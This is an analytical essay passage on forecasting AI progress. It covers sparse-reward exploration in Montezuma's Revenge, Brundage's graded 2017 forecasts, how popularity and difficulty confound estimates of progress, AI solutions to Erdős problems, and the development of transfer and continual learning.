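That is weak evidence about robotics in 2026, because self-driving was the only physical domain in the comparison and the data ended in 2025. Household robots could also be improving faster or slower than cars. They have to handle objects, while a car mostly has to avoid touching them, but a robot that drops a sock can try again.

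To predict when robots will catch up, forecasters need to know how quickly robots are improving at a fixed set of physical tasks. Knowing that robots are clumsy is not enough, because machines can be bad at something and still be improving quickly, as they were with computer use.

### Sparse feedback and Montezuma's Revenge

Some problems are visibly hard from the start because they give a learning system almost no feedback. A reinforcement learning system repeats the actions that earn a reward, so if it never receives one, it has nothing to learn from.

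The standard example is Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s video game. The only rewards in the first room are 100 points for fetching a key and 300 for opening a door, according to *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The player has to climb ladders and avoid deadly hazards to earn either. If fetching the key took ten correct choices in a row from the 18 possible joystick actions, random play would succeed about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. The real game doesn't require such exact moves, but it requires many more of them.

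Finishing the first level is harder still. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that the player has to visit at least 15 of the 24 rooms, collect three of the four keys, and save two of them until near the end. An agent that uses its keys too early gets no sign of the mistake until much later, if at all.

The Google DeepMind system that mastered 29 Atari games in 2015 scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers then looked for ways to make agents explore without outside rewards. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching unfamiliar screens. A neural network with fixed, random connections turns each screen into a set of numbers, and a second network is trained to predict them. The second network's error is larger for screens it has rarely seen, so the error can be used as the reward.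 The agent beat the average human score and occasionally completed the first level. Burda and his colleagues believed theirs was the first method to beat that score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

A few months later, *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga et al., 2019) reported a score of over 43,000, almost four times the previous record. Agents that explore for novelty can lose track of promising places they have already found. Go-Explore keeps a list of these places, returns to one without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. Once it has found a good route, it trains a second system to imitate that route reliably. With extra human knowledge about the game, the average score rose above 650,000.

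*First return, then explore* (2020) reports that Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million after its developers fixed a bug in the software that runs the game. The software treated any score above one million as a penalty of one million, which nobody had noticed because no earlier system had scored that high.

AI systems passed the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge in 2018 and the world record by 2020, three to five years after DeepMind's system scored zero. The game's sparse feedback was a correct sign that it would take longer than most Atari games, but gave little indication of how much longer.

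Go-Explore also benefited because its developers could make the video game run identically every time, which let the agent return exactly to an earlier position. Many real problems don't allow this. *TopoExplore* (2026) reports that Go-Explore needed 57.6 million frames of practice to solve the first level, even with human knowledge about the game. At 60 frames a second, that is about 267 hours of continuous play.

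Learning from sparse feedback remained difficult after Go-Explore had beaten Montezuma's Revenge. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most methods that reward an agent for curiosity still score no points on the game. The paper's new method made meaningful progress within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation.

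## Why popular problems disappoint forecasters

In January 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who followed Atari research closely, gave a 70% chance that an AI system would score above 120% of a professional game tester's score on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge by the end of the year. No system did so reliably. Brundage graded this and his other AI forecasts a year later in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) and concluded that the "hotness" of a research area had been a poor guide.

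### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

Eleven forecasts had come due. The Atari scores in the table are percentages, with random play at 0% and a professional tester at 100%. The median and mean cover about 50 games. The Brier score is the average of the last column.

| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Main basis | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score between 300% and 500% | 80% | Trend | True | 0.04 |
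| Best median Atari score between 400% and 500% | 60% | Trend | True | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score between 1,500% and 4,000% | 60% | Trend | True | 0.16 |
| An Atari system matches A3C, a 2016 algorithm, with 5% as much data | 70% | Impression of a fast trend | True | 0.09 |
| Score above 120% on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | Optimistic experts | False | 0.49 |
| "Really impressive" transfer learning | 70% | Popularity | False | 0.49 |
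| Better than the average human on most speech recognition benchmarks | 60% | An expert's optimism | False | 0.36 |
| Deep learning in one of the top three programs at the annual StarCraft contest | 60% | Early research results | False | 0.36 |
| Scores above 120% on Labyrinth, a set of DeepMind test tasks | 60% | Scores already near 90% | True | 0.16 |
| No human defeats the Go program AlphaGo | 90% | AlphaGo's strength in 2016 | True | 0.01 |
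| No broadly human-level AI | 95% | General knowledge of the field | True | 0.003 |

For the three forecasts of Atari scores, Brundage plotted the best published results and extended the line by eye. He found that such forecasts did well compared with those based on a few experts, gut feeling or popularity. He thought popularity was a weak predictor because people often work on problems that are difficult and intellectually interesting as well as important and timely, and he gave transfer learning as an example.

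Brundage reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always answering 50%. But his sum of twelve terms seems to include one by mistake. That term is a 60% forecast scored as false, which matches a side forecast that either of two 2016 techniques would contribute to a breakthrough in transfer learning. Brundage writes that he did not count this forecast. Without it, the score is 0.21.

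The four Atari forecasts at the top of the table have an average score of 0.11. The next four, which relied on experts, popularity or early results, average 0.43. The gap arose because all four forecasts in the first group came true and none in the second did. Brundage was about equally confident in both groups, with average probabilities of 68% and 65%.

This is thin evidence for a general rule. The two forecasts of median Atari scores overlap, since any median between 400% and 500% makes both true, and a single system, Ape-X, settled both with a median of 434%. If the three score forecasts count as one, two forecasts came true and four failed. Luck alone would divide the outcomes between the groups this neatly about one time in 15, and even that figure overstates the evidence, because the groups were chosen after the outcomes were known. Brundage also knew Atari research much better than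 speech recognition, so his knowledge of the field may have mattered more than the method. Only the transfer learning forecast relied mainly on popularity, so his remark about hotness is based on one case.

The Atari successes also depended heavily on computing power. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage grade the forecasts, pointed out that Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. He thought all three score forecasts would have failed if the systems had been compared at equal computing power. The best median score Brundage could find with resources similar to those of 2016 was 223%. Marking the three forecasts as false would raise the Atari group's average Brier score from 0.11 to 0.36 and the overall score to 0.30, which is worse than always answering 50%.

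Brundage was still right to count them as true, because they did not mention computing power. Forecasters can successfully extend a trend without knowing what drives it, as long as the cause continues. But someone who used the 2017 scores to measure progress in algorithms would have overestimated it.

The transfer learning forecast had a different weakness, because it required one achievement that experts or the press would find really impressive. Sebastian Ruder, a transfer learning specialist Brundage consulted, thought most experts would see significant progress in 2017 but disagree about which achievement stood out. The forecast therefore failed even though the problem was progressing, and large gains in language processing followed in 2018. On speech recognition, Brundage suspected that a bigger effort to collect data might have been enough. The largest training sets still had about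 20,000 hours of transcribed speech, and he thought researchers might need several hundred thousand hours to test this.

### How attention can help and still predict nothing

In Brundage's explanation, difficulty confounds the relationship between a problem's popularity and its rate of progress because it affects both. If hard problems attract researchers and also progress slowly, popular problems may progress no faster than others even if every extra researcher helps.

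Suppose that

progress = a · effort − b · difficulty

where a is how much a unit of effort helps and b is how much a unit of difficulty hurts. A forecaster who knows the effort and progress on many problems, but not their difficulty, might fit a straight line to the data. Its slope would be

slope = a − b · cov(effort, difficulty) / var(effort)

The variance, var, measures how widely effort varies between problems. The covariance, cov, is positive if harder problems tend to get more effort. The second term is the error caused by leaving out difficulty.

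Let effort equal difficulty plus independent noise, which stands for fashion, funding and other influences unrelated to difficulty. If difficulty and noise both have a variance of 1, the covariance of effort and difficulty is 1 and the variance of effort is 2. With a = 1 and b = 2, the slope is 1 − 2 · (1/2) = 0. Four problems are enough to show the effect, with all values relative to the average problem.

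| Problem | Difficulty | Noise | Effort | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard and fashionable | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hard and unfashionable | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Easy and fashionable | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Easy and unfashionable | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

Of the two hard problems, the one with two more units of effort progresses two units faster, and the same is true of the two easy ones. But across all four, average progress is zero at every level of effort.

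Popularity still helps a forecaster compare problems of similar difficulty. In the example, effort alone explains none of the variation in progress and difficulty alone explains half, but together they explain all of it.

Forecasters can also overestimate the effect of effort, because researchers may avoid hard problems, as Hamming recommended when nobody has a reasonable way to attack them. If effort in the example equals noise minus difficulty, the slope becomes 2, twice the true effect of effort, and a forecaster would expect too much from a funding boom. Determining which error is more common in AI would take more evidence than one failed forecast about transfer learning.

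### Attention that follows progress

Attention to a problem may result from progress rather than cause it. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found published solutions to ten problems that a website listed as open. The site collects the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed more than a thousand. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention to the site then rose sharply, which led to further AI solutions. Someone who compared total attention with total progress for 2025 would wrongly count the first ten solutions as a result of the attention they had attracted.

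Luck helps to explain why popular problems disappoint. Suppose half the variation in yearly progress between problems comes from lasting differences and half from luck. A problem that gained 20 percentage points more than average one year should gain only about 10 points more than average the next. If the good year makes the problem popular, its new followers will probably see progress slow, even though the problem hasn't become harder.

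Progress can also drive people away. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, stopped trying once AI systems began to solve them because he saw no point in continuing. A count of the mathematicians working on these problems would therefore show falling attention even as solutions arrived faster, though a count that included AI agents might show attention rising.

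### Problems that leave the sample or never enter it

Forecasters usually choose from problems that are still unsolved, and among these, popular problems can be harder on average than obscure ones even if the two groups started out equally hard. Suppose there are 100 popular problems and 100 obscure ones, and half of each group is easy and half hard. Researchers solve 90% of the easy popular problems, 10% of the easy obscure ones and none of the hard ones. Of the problems left, 50 of the 55 popular ones are hard, compared with 50 of the 95 obscure ones.

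| | Popular | Obscure |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems at the start | 50 | 50 |
| Easy problems still open | 5 | 45 |
| Hard problems still open | 50 | 50 |
| Share of open problems that are easy | 9% | 47% |

A forecaster who arrives at this point will find that the obscure problems are solved much faster, because researchers have already solved most of the easy popular ones. Popularity therefore correlates with slower progress, even though researchers ignored difficulty when they chose what to work on.

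The same process may be speeding up now that AI systems can try problems in bulk. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), has warned that good open problems are being used up and could become scarce. If he is right, AI will solve old problems more slowly than it did in 2026, unless the systems improve quickly enough to compensate.

The tendency to build benchmarks where progress is near also filters the evidence, because problems that take years of work without producing results may never enter the data. In the four-problem example, if only problems with at least average progress got a benchmark, the hard, unfashionable one would be excluded. The only hard problem left would be the one with the most effort, which would strengthen the link between effort and difficulty.

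Choosing problems for convenience has a similar effect. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes two collections of open mathematical problems, HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems, that include only problems whose answer is an object a program can check, such as a graph or a formula. Most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, so these collections leave out most research mathematics. Progress on them could be faster or slower than on mathematics as a whole.

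### Were the Erdős problems hard or neglected?

The Erdős problems are a useful test because many had been open for decades. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs the website that collects them. In August 2026 it listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them still open. According to Quanta, he hoped modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave a core of difficult ones.

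An "open" label on the site is weak evidence that anyone has tried to solve the problem. Sawhney and Sellke, in their chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), explain that the label roughly means at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

In December 2025, Feng and his colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind or universities, ran an AI agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems then listed as open. The agent checked its own answers and put forward 212 as possibly correct. Human mathematicians could clearly grade 200 of these:

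- 137 were fundamentally flawed.
- 50 were technically correct but answered a misreading or a faulty version of the question, often a trivial one.
- 13 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.

Of the 13, eight already had solutions in the literature and five seemed to be new, down from nine before a longer literature search. A passing remark in a 1981 paper had answered one of the eight, problem 1089, though the paper's authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked the question. Another of the eight, problem 397, was almost the same as a question from a 2012 Chinese olympiad selection test. The project's experts thought that none of the five new solutions would have made a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of exercises for graduate students.

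Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems had remained open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This is convincing for the 13 but isn't evidence about the other 687, because a system that can solve only easy problems will solve easy ones however hard the rest are. The figure of 13 out of 700 is also not a success rate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, points out that it mixes new solutions with old ones found in the literature, and that nobody had checked whether all 700 problems were really open.

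Other accounts of the first wave agree that many of the solved problems had been neglected. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column after October 2025, mostly through literature searches. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) says the January 2026 solutions were generally regarded as low-hanging fruit. Problem 728, for example, had actually been open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods.

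On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Neglect can't explain this result, which Adamczewski and Bloom count among three AI solutions to famous problems that had been the subject of many papers and partial results.

To test AI systems on problems of that kind for Epoch AI, Bloom picked the 68 open conjectures that seemed to him the most difficult and interesting. Most had received a lot of attention from mathematicians. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The table compares the results with two earlier efforts.

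| Effort | How the problems were chosen | Attempted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Everything listed as open | 700 problems | 5 apparently new solutions |
| Google DeepMind, reported in May 2026 | Whatever volunteers had already written in Lean | 353 statements | 9 statements resolved |
| Epoch AI's first run, reported in September 2026 | Bloom's selection | 68 conjectures | 2 solved by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models |
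| Any person or AI system, by 29 October 2026 | Bloom's selection | The same 68 | 17 solved |

The 9 in the second row overstates how many problems were resolved, because the statements included separate parts and variants of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom judge that only four whole problems were unambiguously resolved.

The last row comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). A quarter of the problems on a list chosen for difficulty were solved within about two months, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. The models Epoch had evaluated couldn't have learned the solutions in training, because their training data ended earlier. But the rows of the table don't form a trend, because the systems, budgets and problems differ from row to row. To learn whether popular problems are now solved faster or slower than obscure ones, a forecaster would need to compare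 the 68 problems with the nearly 600 others that were open in August, over the same period and with the same effort.

Even well-studied problems can be easier than they look. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, for $47 to $271 each. Many mathematicians had presumably looked at this problem without finding the counterexample. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that some famous problems may need only a small change to existing methods that everybody has missed. A long record of human failure is evidence that a problem is hard, but it may be hard only for people.

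The costs also show why the number of problems solved is a poor measure of progress without the number attempted. Epoch AI made further attempts with larger budgets, and Astra solved five of the 68 problems in total. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. In a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom quote, Tao complained that only successes are announced. If companies report only the successful attempts, the problems will look easier and cheaper to solve than they are.

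Most of the problems that AI solved up to January 2026 had therefore been neglected, while several of those it solved from May onwards were closer to hard. All of them were labelled "unsolved", so a forecaster could have told the two kinds apart only by finding out how much work people had already done on each problem, for example by counting the papers about it.

### Ways to separate effort from difficulty

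One method is to give every problem the same effort. Google DeepMind ran one agent on 700 problems in a week, and Epoch allows each model $300 and 72 hours per problem. Differences in the results then reflect luck and how hard the problems are for that system. A researcher could count the papers written about each Erdős problem before 2025 and check whether AI failed more often on the much-studied ones. That would directly measure the link between attention and difficulty, but only for mathematics problems that were still open when the experiment began.

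Another approach is to estimate each problem's difficulty and compare problems that seem equally hard. This works only as well as the estimates. Suppose that, in the earlier example, a forecaster has a measure of difficulty in which half of the variation is random error. Adding this measure to the regression raises the estimated effect of effort from zero to one third, but the true effect is 1. A weak measure, such as the number of years a problem has been open, would leave most of the confounding.

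Using last year's attention to predict this year's progress helps with reverse causation, because this year's progress can't have caused last year's attention. But the lag doesn't address confounding by difficulty, because a problem that was hard last year is usually still hard. In the four-problem example, if effort and difficulty stay the same, the slope is also zero for last year's attention.

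Comparing each problem with itself over time removes any difficulty that stays constant. Under the formula, one more unit of effort raises progress by a, however hard the problem is. But effort can look less useful than it is if the remaining work gets harder as the easy gains run out, or more useful if researchers move in because they have heard that a solution is near. Tao says that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. In such cases attention rises before any progress becomes public, and using a lag of a month or a year won't show whether attention or progress came first.

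The most convincing evidence would come from changes in research effort that are unrelated to a problem's prospects. Suppose a funder receives equally good proposals on 40 problems, has money for 20 and chooses them by lottery. If the winning problems end up with 30% more research effort and progress 15% faster than the others, each extra 1% of effort speeds up progress by about half a per cent. The lottery makes it unlikely that the winners were systematically easier. An unexpected cut to one agency's budget could also provide this evidence if the agency did not choose its problems based on their difficulty, or if researchers compare each problem's progress before and after the cut.

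The money must also affect progress only through the effort being measured. If a grant pays for computers as well as researchers, a study that measures effort by head count will attribute the computers' contribution to the researchers. If the winners hire people away from the 20 problems that lost, the difference in progress between the two groups will overstate what the grants added to the field as a whole.

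Advances made in other fields make all these methods less reliable, because a count of one field's researchers leaves them out. Erdil and colleagues say a measure of research effort should at least predict progress better than assuming that effort has no effect, and they report that often no available measure does. A study of funding shocks would therefore need large shocks or many problems to detect an effect of realistic size.

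## Transfer learning from 2016 to 2026

Transfer learning was the popular problem that Brundage's 2017 forecast got wrong, and a year later it became one of the fastest-moving areas of AI. The method that succeeded was different from the two he had expected to help. Those two were aimed largely at continual learning, a related problem that has progressed much more slowly.

### How the two problems differ

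Transfer learning only requires that what a system learned on one task helps it with another, while continual learning requires the system to learn new tasks in sequence without losing the old ones. A hospital that adapts a general image classifier to X-rays needs only transfer learning, because the classifier no longer has to recognise dogs. A household robot that learns to cook and then to clean needs continual learning, because it has to keep doing both.

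Ruder (2017), in *Transfer Learning*, gives a more exact definition. A domain consists of the possible inputs, X, and how likely each one is, P(X). A task consists of the possible answers, Y, and how likely each answer is for a given input, P(Y|X). Transfer learning covers any case in which the old and new settings differ in at least one of these:

- X: the new documents are in another language.
- P(X): a pedestrian detector that learned from daytime photographs has to work at night.
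- Y: the detector has to find cyclists instead of pedestrians.
- P(Y|X): spam is more common in the new setting, so the same message is more likely to be spam.

In 2016, researchers already routinely trained a network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then adapted it to other image tasks. *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, Ruder's 2018 essay in The Gradient, cites a 2014 result in which this worked well with as few as one labelled example per category. Nothing comparable existed for language in 2016. A forecast about "transfer learning" therefore covered some problems that researchers had largely solved and others that they had barely started on.

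### Why researchers expected progress

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, said in a December 2016 tutorial at NIPS, a machine learning conference, that transfer learning would be the next driver of the field's commercial success, after supervised learning (learning from labelled examples). He illustrated the prediction with a chart whose axes had no labels. A 2016 tutorial at another conference, IJCAI, described transfer as the most significant challenge that could slow the growth of machine learning.

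Ruder gave reasons for Ng's prediction. Supervised learning had made models accurate enough for products used by millions of people, but the models needed huge labelled datasets, and their performance dropped when conditions changed. Speech recognisers, for example, had trouble with children and people with unusual accents. Companies could not afford to label data for every such case. These are good reasons to think transfer learning was important, but they don't show how or when anyone would achieve it.

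It is also unclear how popular transfer learning was. Brundage remembered it as "much-hyped as an area for immediate work in 2016". Ruder wrote in 2017 that it was getting relatively little visibility compared with unsupervised learning (learning without labels) and reinforcement learning, and that industry hardly used it. Brundage knew game-playing research best and Ruder knew language, so they may have been describing attention in different fields. A forecaster who relied on researchers' impressions of its popularity would have got different answers depending on whom they asked.

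### Elastic weight consolidation

Both methods that Brundage named came from Google DeepMind in 2016 and addressed catastrophic forgetting. If a neural network learns task A and then trains only on task B, it abruptly gets worse at A, because the training changes the weights (the strengths of the network's connections) that A depended on.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which makes important weights harder to change. While learning task B, the network minimises

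L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the error on task B, θ_i is the current value of weight i, and θ*_A,i is its value after task A. F_i comes from a statistical measure called Fisher information and estimates how much task A depends on weight i. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights that matter more to task A.

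Suppose λ is 2, one weight has an F of 100, and another has an F of 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 adds 1 to the penalty, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.01. The network will therefore learn task B mostly by changing weights that task A hardly uses. This can work because a large network usually has many settings of its weights that perform equally well on a task, and a setting that suits B is likely to lie near the one learned for A.

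Kirkpatrick and his colleagues tested EWC on a series of tasks made from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by scrambling the pixels differently for each task. With ordinary training, the network got worse at earlier tasks as it learned new ones. Protecting all weights equally reduced this forgetting but left the network too rigid to learn new tasks well. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

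They then trained agents on ten Atari games in turn. Each game added at most one point to the total score, for human-level play, so the maximum was ten. Without EWC the total stayed below one, because the agent never learned to play more than one game. With EWC it learned several, but it still scored less than ten separate networks would have. Kirkpatrick and colleagues think this shortfall is mainly because EWC overestimates the certainty that some weights are unimportant.

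The EWC experiments mainly showed that an agent could remember an old skill while learning a new one. They did not show that the old skill made the new one much easier to learn, so EWC was unlikely to lead to a breakthrough in transfer learning even if it worked as intended.

### Progressive neural networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, tried to get both memory and transfer. Their system adds a new network, called a column, for every task and freezes the old ones. Each layer of the new column receives signals from the layer below it and from the corresponding layers of all earlier columns:

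h_i(k) = f( W_i(k) · h_{i−1}(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i(k,j) · h_{i−1}(j) )

Here h_i(k) is the output of layer i in column k, and f sets negative values to zero. W holds the connections within the new column, and U holds those from earlier columns. Training changes only the new column's W and U, so the system keeps everything the earlier columns learned. The new column can use this or ignore it.

The system grows faster than the number of tasks. If the links from each old column to a new one need as many weights as a column itself, the tenth task adds about ten networks' worth of weights, and all ten tasks together need about 55. Rusu and colleagues reduced this with small intermediate layers, which keep the combined size of a new column's links to the old ones to roughly that of one network. Ten tasks then need about 19 networks' worth. They found that the system used only a fraction of the added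 capacity, and a smaller fraction as the number of columns grew. It also needed the current task to be specified. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) adds that such methods can do worse than simpler ones when there is too little data to train the new weights.

The table shows how well agents did over the course of training on a new game, as a percentage of the result for a network trained only on that game. The first number is the mean over pairs of old and new games, and the number in brackets is the median.

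| Method | Variants of Pong | Atari games | 3D mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the whole old network | 181 (160) | 133 (110) | 235 (112) |
| Two columns, the first one random | 134 (131) | 96 (95) | 185 (108) |
| Two columns, the first one trained | 209 (169) | 132 (112) | 491 (115) |

Progressive networks clearly did best on the variants of Pong, which were similar by design. On the Atari games they did no better than retraining an old network, which researchers already did. In the mazes, the gap between the mean and the median shows that a few cases produced most of the advantage. The middle row is a control in which the network's first column was untrained. It still beat training from scratch in two of the three groups, so part of the gain there did not come from transfer. All the figures come from the best three of 25 runs.

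### Language models and the turning point of 2018

Language researchers already used a limited kind of transfer. Since 2013 they had computed word vectors (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) from large collections of text and used them as the first layer of a new network. This typically raised scores by two or three percentage points when labelled data was scarce. The rest of the network still had to learn from scratch how words combine into sentences.

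Ruder wrote in 2017 that learning to recognise objects taught a network things useful for most other vision tasks, but that an equivalent task for language seemed out of reach. He thought the closest candidate was language modelling, or predicting the next word. In October 2017, the abstract of his talk *Transfer Learning for NLP* still described the field as beginning to learn how to transfer knowledge.

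Three months later, Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, presented a method called ULMFiT that used language modelling for exactly this purpose. *Low Resource Text Classification with ULMFit and Backtranslation* (2019) sets out its three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next word in a large collection of Wikipedia articles. This is pre-training, and it needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the answers.
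2. Continue the same training on text from the target task, such as film reviews.
3. Train the network on labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative.

The second and third steps are called fine-tuning. They could destroy what the network had learned from Wikipedia, so Howard and Ruder changed the layers nearest the input more slowly and started the final step by training only the top of the network. These precautions served the same purpose as EWC but were much simpler. They only had to preserve knowledge that helped with the new task, even if the network became worse at predicting Wikipedia text.

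ULMFiT beat specialised systems on six text classification tasks with the same architecture. Howard and Ruder reported 18 to 24% fewer errors than the previous best on most of the datasets. On film reviews, the error rate was 5.2% for one model and 4.6% for a pair, one reading the text forwards and the other backwards, although a later rerun of the published code did slightly worse. The saving in labelled data was larger. According to *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP*, pre-trained models often needed a tenth as many labelled examples or fewer to match models trained from scratch.

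Other groups reached similar results in the same year. ELMo kept the pre-trained network fixed and passed its output to a separate model for each task. OpenAI fine-tuned all of its first GPT model, which was a transformer. In October 2018, Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced BERT, a transformer that learned by filling in missing words using the text on both sides. BERT raised the best score on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tests, by 7.7 percentage points to 80.5.

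Ruder had advised Brundage in January 2018 that no single result of 2017 stood out. By July, in his essay for The Gradient, he was describing a turning point. He gave several reasons:

- The new methods transferred a whole network instead of one layer.
- Predicting the next word takes grammar, meaning and some knowledge of the world. To continue "The service was poor, but the food was", a model has to understand that "but" signals a contrast.
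- Text is free and almost unlimited, including in many languages for which little labelled data exists.
- The same approach had improved results on a wide range of tasks, and ELMo's gains on well-studied benchmarks were often 10 to 20%.

He also predicted that within a year most practitioners would be downloading pre-trained language models instead of word vectors. As a co-inventor of ULMFiT, he had an interest in making this prediction, but he was right. A 2019 tutorial by Ruder, Peters and colleagues, *Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing*, reported significant improvements on many language tasks during the previous two years, although nobody had a good theory of why pre-training worked so well.

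### Continual learning since 2016

Pre-training mostly avoids the problem of forgetting. A language model learns grammar, history and programming from mixed text, so it doesn't forget one subject while learning another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had pointed out that networks don't forget when examples from all tasks are mixed during training. But this doesn't help when a finished model has to learn something new, unless its developers also train it again on some of the old material.

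van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, showed how much the results depend on what the network is told. They trained networks on pairs of digits in turn, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. They then tested them in three ways. In the easiest test, the network knew which pair it was looking at. In another, it had to say whether the digit was the first or second of its pair without knowing the pair. In the hardest, it had to name the digit.

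| Training method | Pair known | Pair unknown | Name the digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair after another | 87.2% | 59.2% | 19.9% |
| EWC | 98.6% | 64.0% | Failed |
| All pairs together | 99.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

The 19.9% in the top row is what a network gets if it recognises only the last two digits it learned. EWC seemed to nearly solve the problem in the easiest test but did not help in the hardest, although the images were the same. Only methods that used replay, which mixes old examples or imitations of them into the new training, scored above 90% when the pair was unknown. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) found that simply storing some old examples worked much better than a later version of EWC. Kirkpatrick and his colleagues had rejected storage because the stored data would grow with the number of tasks. Privacy rules can also prevent developers from keeping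 old data.

EWC was still a subject of basic research in 2025. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) tested it on scrambled and rotated digits in a replication also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They confirmed that it greatly reduced forgetting and slightly slowed the learning of new tasks. This supports the original finding but gives little evidence of whether EWC would work in a large language model.

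By then continual learning was attracting new attention as something AI might need in order to replace human workers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a major obstacle in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that an employee gets better over months by learning from mistakes, while a language model starts each conversation with the same abilities. Developers can put notes from earlier work into a model's prompt, but this doesn't change its weights, and Patel doubted that notes could capture everything a person learns on the job.

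Newer methods have reduced forgetting in language models. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with many memory slots. Training on a new fact changes only the slots that the fact activates unusually strongly. After the model learned new facts, its score on an older question-answering test fell by 11%, compared with 89% when training could change every weight. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer with an example of the new skill in its prompt, then trains it to give similar answers without the example. This preserved old skills better than ordinary fine-tuning did.

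In these experiments, researchers chose the tasks and presented them in an orderly sequence. A system that learns at work isn't told when one task ends and another begins. Van de Ven and Tolias warned in 2019 that continual learning could be much harder without clear boundaries between tasks. The system would also have to decide what is worth learning, and avoid learning from errors or from people who want to mislead it.

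### What a forecaster could have predicted in 2016

The table applies the four factors to evidence available in late 2016. It is a reconstruction made after the outcome was known, when it is easy to find the right evidence.

| Factor | Evidence in late 2016 | Forecast for 2017 | Forecast for 2018 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Excitement about new methods for game-playing agents, but little use in industry | A visible advance, probably in games | Further advances if effort kept growing |
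| Importance | Labelled data was expensive, and most applications had little of it | More investment, with no particular date for results | Strong commercial effort |
| Timeliness | Transfer worked for images, text was plentiful, and researchers had tried language-model pre-training in 2015 | An advance in language was possible | An advance in language was likely |
| Difficulty | Researchers had studied forgetting since 1989 without a general solution | No general solution to continual learning | Fast progress only where forgetting didn't matter |

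Of the predictors, timeliness fits this case best. ULMFiT relied on an idea from 2015, a collection of Wikipedia text from 2016 and a refined type of LSTM from 2017. It didn't need the transformer, so the turning point could have come almost as soon without that architecture, though BERT and GPT depended on it. But few people could have recognised at the time that the problem was ready to be solved. Ruder knew the field well and identified language modelling as the best candidate, yet less than a year before he published a general solution, he still thought one was out of reach.

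In 2016, "transfer learning" could mean adapting a model once, which turned out to be fairly easy, or building an agent that keeps learning for years, which is still unsolved. Considering difficulty would have helped only a forecaster who separated these two problems. Brundage concluded from his failed forecast that transfer learning was harder than he had realised. The events of 2018 suggest that he was right about building an agent that keeps learning, but not about adapting a model once.

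Popularity was arguably a good guide to the problem, but not to the timing or the method. Brundage's forecast would very probably have come true with a deadline one year later. But even if he was right about the problem, 70% was too high for a single year. A forecaster who was certain of a breakthrough by the end of 2020, but had no idea in which of the four years it would come, should have given 25% for 2017, which would have had a squared error of 0.06 instead of 0.49.

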